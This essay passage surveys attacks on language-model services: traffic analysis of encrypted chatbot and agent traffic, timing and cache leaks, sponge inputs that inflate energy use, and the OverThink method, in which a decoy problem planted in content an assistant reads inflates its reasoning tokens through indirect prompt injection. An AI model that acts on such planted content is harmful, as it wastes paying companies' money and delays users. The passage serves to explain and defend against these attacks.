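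Encrypted chat traffic without added protection still reveals a lot. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten open models. From the encrypted traffic, they identified the model 97.7 per cent of the time and the type of request, such as summarising or writing code, 76.7 per cent of the time. Guessing would have been right 10 and 17 per cent of the time, respectively. They ran the models on their own server, so they did not test commercial providers' fixes. Every exchange also belonged to one of a few known categories, so the classifier never had to find a rare topic among unrelated chats.

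Agents may reveal more than chatbots because their tools produce distinctive bursts of traffic. Pouryousef and colleagues identified, with up to 90.7 per cent accuracy, which of ten kinds of task a team of agents was doing. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) also finds recognisable patterns in agents' traffic, but claims that traffic from an ordinary text chatbot reveals little beyond the length and frequency of conversations. The Whisper Leak results contradict that claim, at least for unprotected services.

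### What would leak without streaming

Most of this leakage comes from streaming. An eavesdropper can observe up to 300 sizes and times when a product streams a 300-token reply, but only one total size and one total delay when it sends the reply all at once. The attack by Weiss and colleagues would then have almost no data to use. A provider can stop streaming without retraining the model, whereas memorised text stays in the parameters however the product delivers its output.

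The totals can still reveal something about the input, because the amount of work depends on it. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier research that inferred the target language of a translation from how long it took, since the same sentence needs more tokens in some languages than in others. Another attack exploited caches, which let a server reuse work it has already done for an earlier prompt. An attacker using the same server can submit a guess, and an unusually quick response suggests somebody else recently sent similar text. Providers choose whether to use a cache, just as they choose whether to stream, but the variation in reply length comes from the model.

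### Sponge examples

An attacker can also exploit this variation to make a model do as much work as possible. In 2020, Shumailov and colleagues introduced sponge examples, which are inputs that raise a model's energy use or delay. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) quotes their observation that inputs of the same size can take very different amounts of time and energy to process.

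Many of the numbers inside a neural network are zero for a typical input, and some hardware saves work by skipping them. According to the survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), an attacker can choose an input that produces fewer zeros and so requires more operations. Language models are easier targets because their work grows with the number of tokens in the input and reply. A string of odd characters can split into many more tokens than an ordinary phrase of the same length, and some requests lead to much longer replies than others.

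*Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) summarises the original results, in which attackers with full access to language-processing models raised energy use and delay about thirtyfold. In a black-box test, a single input increased a commercial translation service's response time from about a millisecond to several seconds. Those systems predate today's chatbots, so the ratios do not apply to them. The paper also mentions a related attack, sponge poisoning, in which someone who controls part of the training data makes the finished model use more energy.

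### Decoy problems for reasoning models

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, can use very different numbers of tokens on questions of similar length. *OverThink* (2025) exploits this through indirect prompt injection. The attacker plants a decoy problem in content that the assistant will read, and the model works on the decoy as well as the user's question. The final answer stays much the same, so the user has little reason to suspect an attack.

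The attack multiplied the number of reasoning tokens by up to 46 on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, by up to 27 on FreshQA, which asks about current facts, and by up to 12 on MuSR, which requires several steps of reasoning. Coding agents used up to 12.7 times as many tokens. These are maximum increases in tokens, and the delay may not grow by the same factor. Filtering, paraphrasing and guardrails against prompt injection were largely ineffective. *CODE* (2026) describes an attack with the same aim that poisons the document collection a model searches and needs no access to the model itself.

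These attacks work because the length of the model's reasoning depends on text that a stranger can alter. They do not involve streaming. A filter that looks for harmful answers can miss them, since the answer may be correct.

### Who pays, and what a limit can do

If a company builds its assistant on another firm's model and pays by the token, the company pays for the extra tokens, not the person who published the decoy. Suppose an answer normally takes 1,000 reasoning tokens at $10 per million, which is one cent. A 46-fold increase raises that to 46 cents, so an assistant that answers 10,000 such questions a day would cost $4,600 a day instead of $100. With a flat monthly subscription, the provider pays unless the extra tokens count towards the customer's allowance. In either case the user may wait longer, and other users may too if the servers are busy.

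Limits on each account can slow down someone who sends sponge examples directly, but they do little against OverThink, because the requests come from honest users whose assistants read the attacker's page. A limit on each reply works better. If the company in the example allowed at most 8,000 reasoning tokens per reply, the worst increase would be eightfold. But a model that reaches the limit while still working on the decoy may never answer the user's question, and the limit would also cut off honest users whose questions need 10,000 reasoning tokens.
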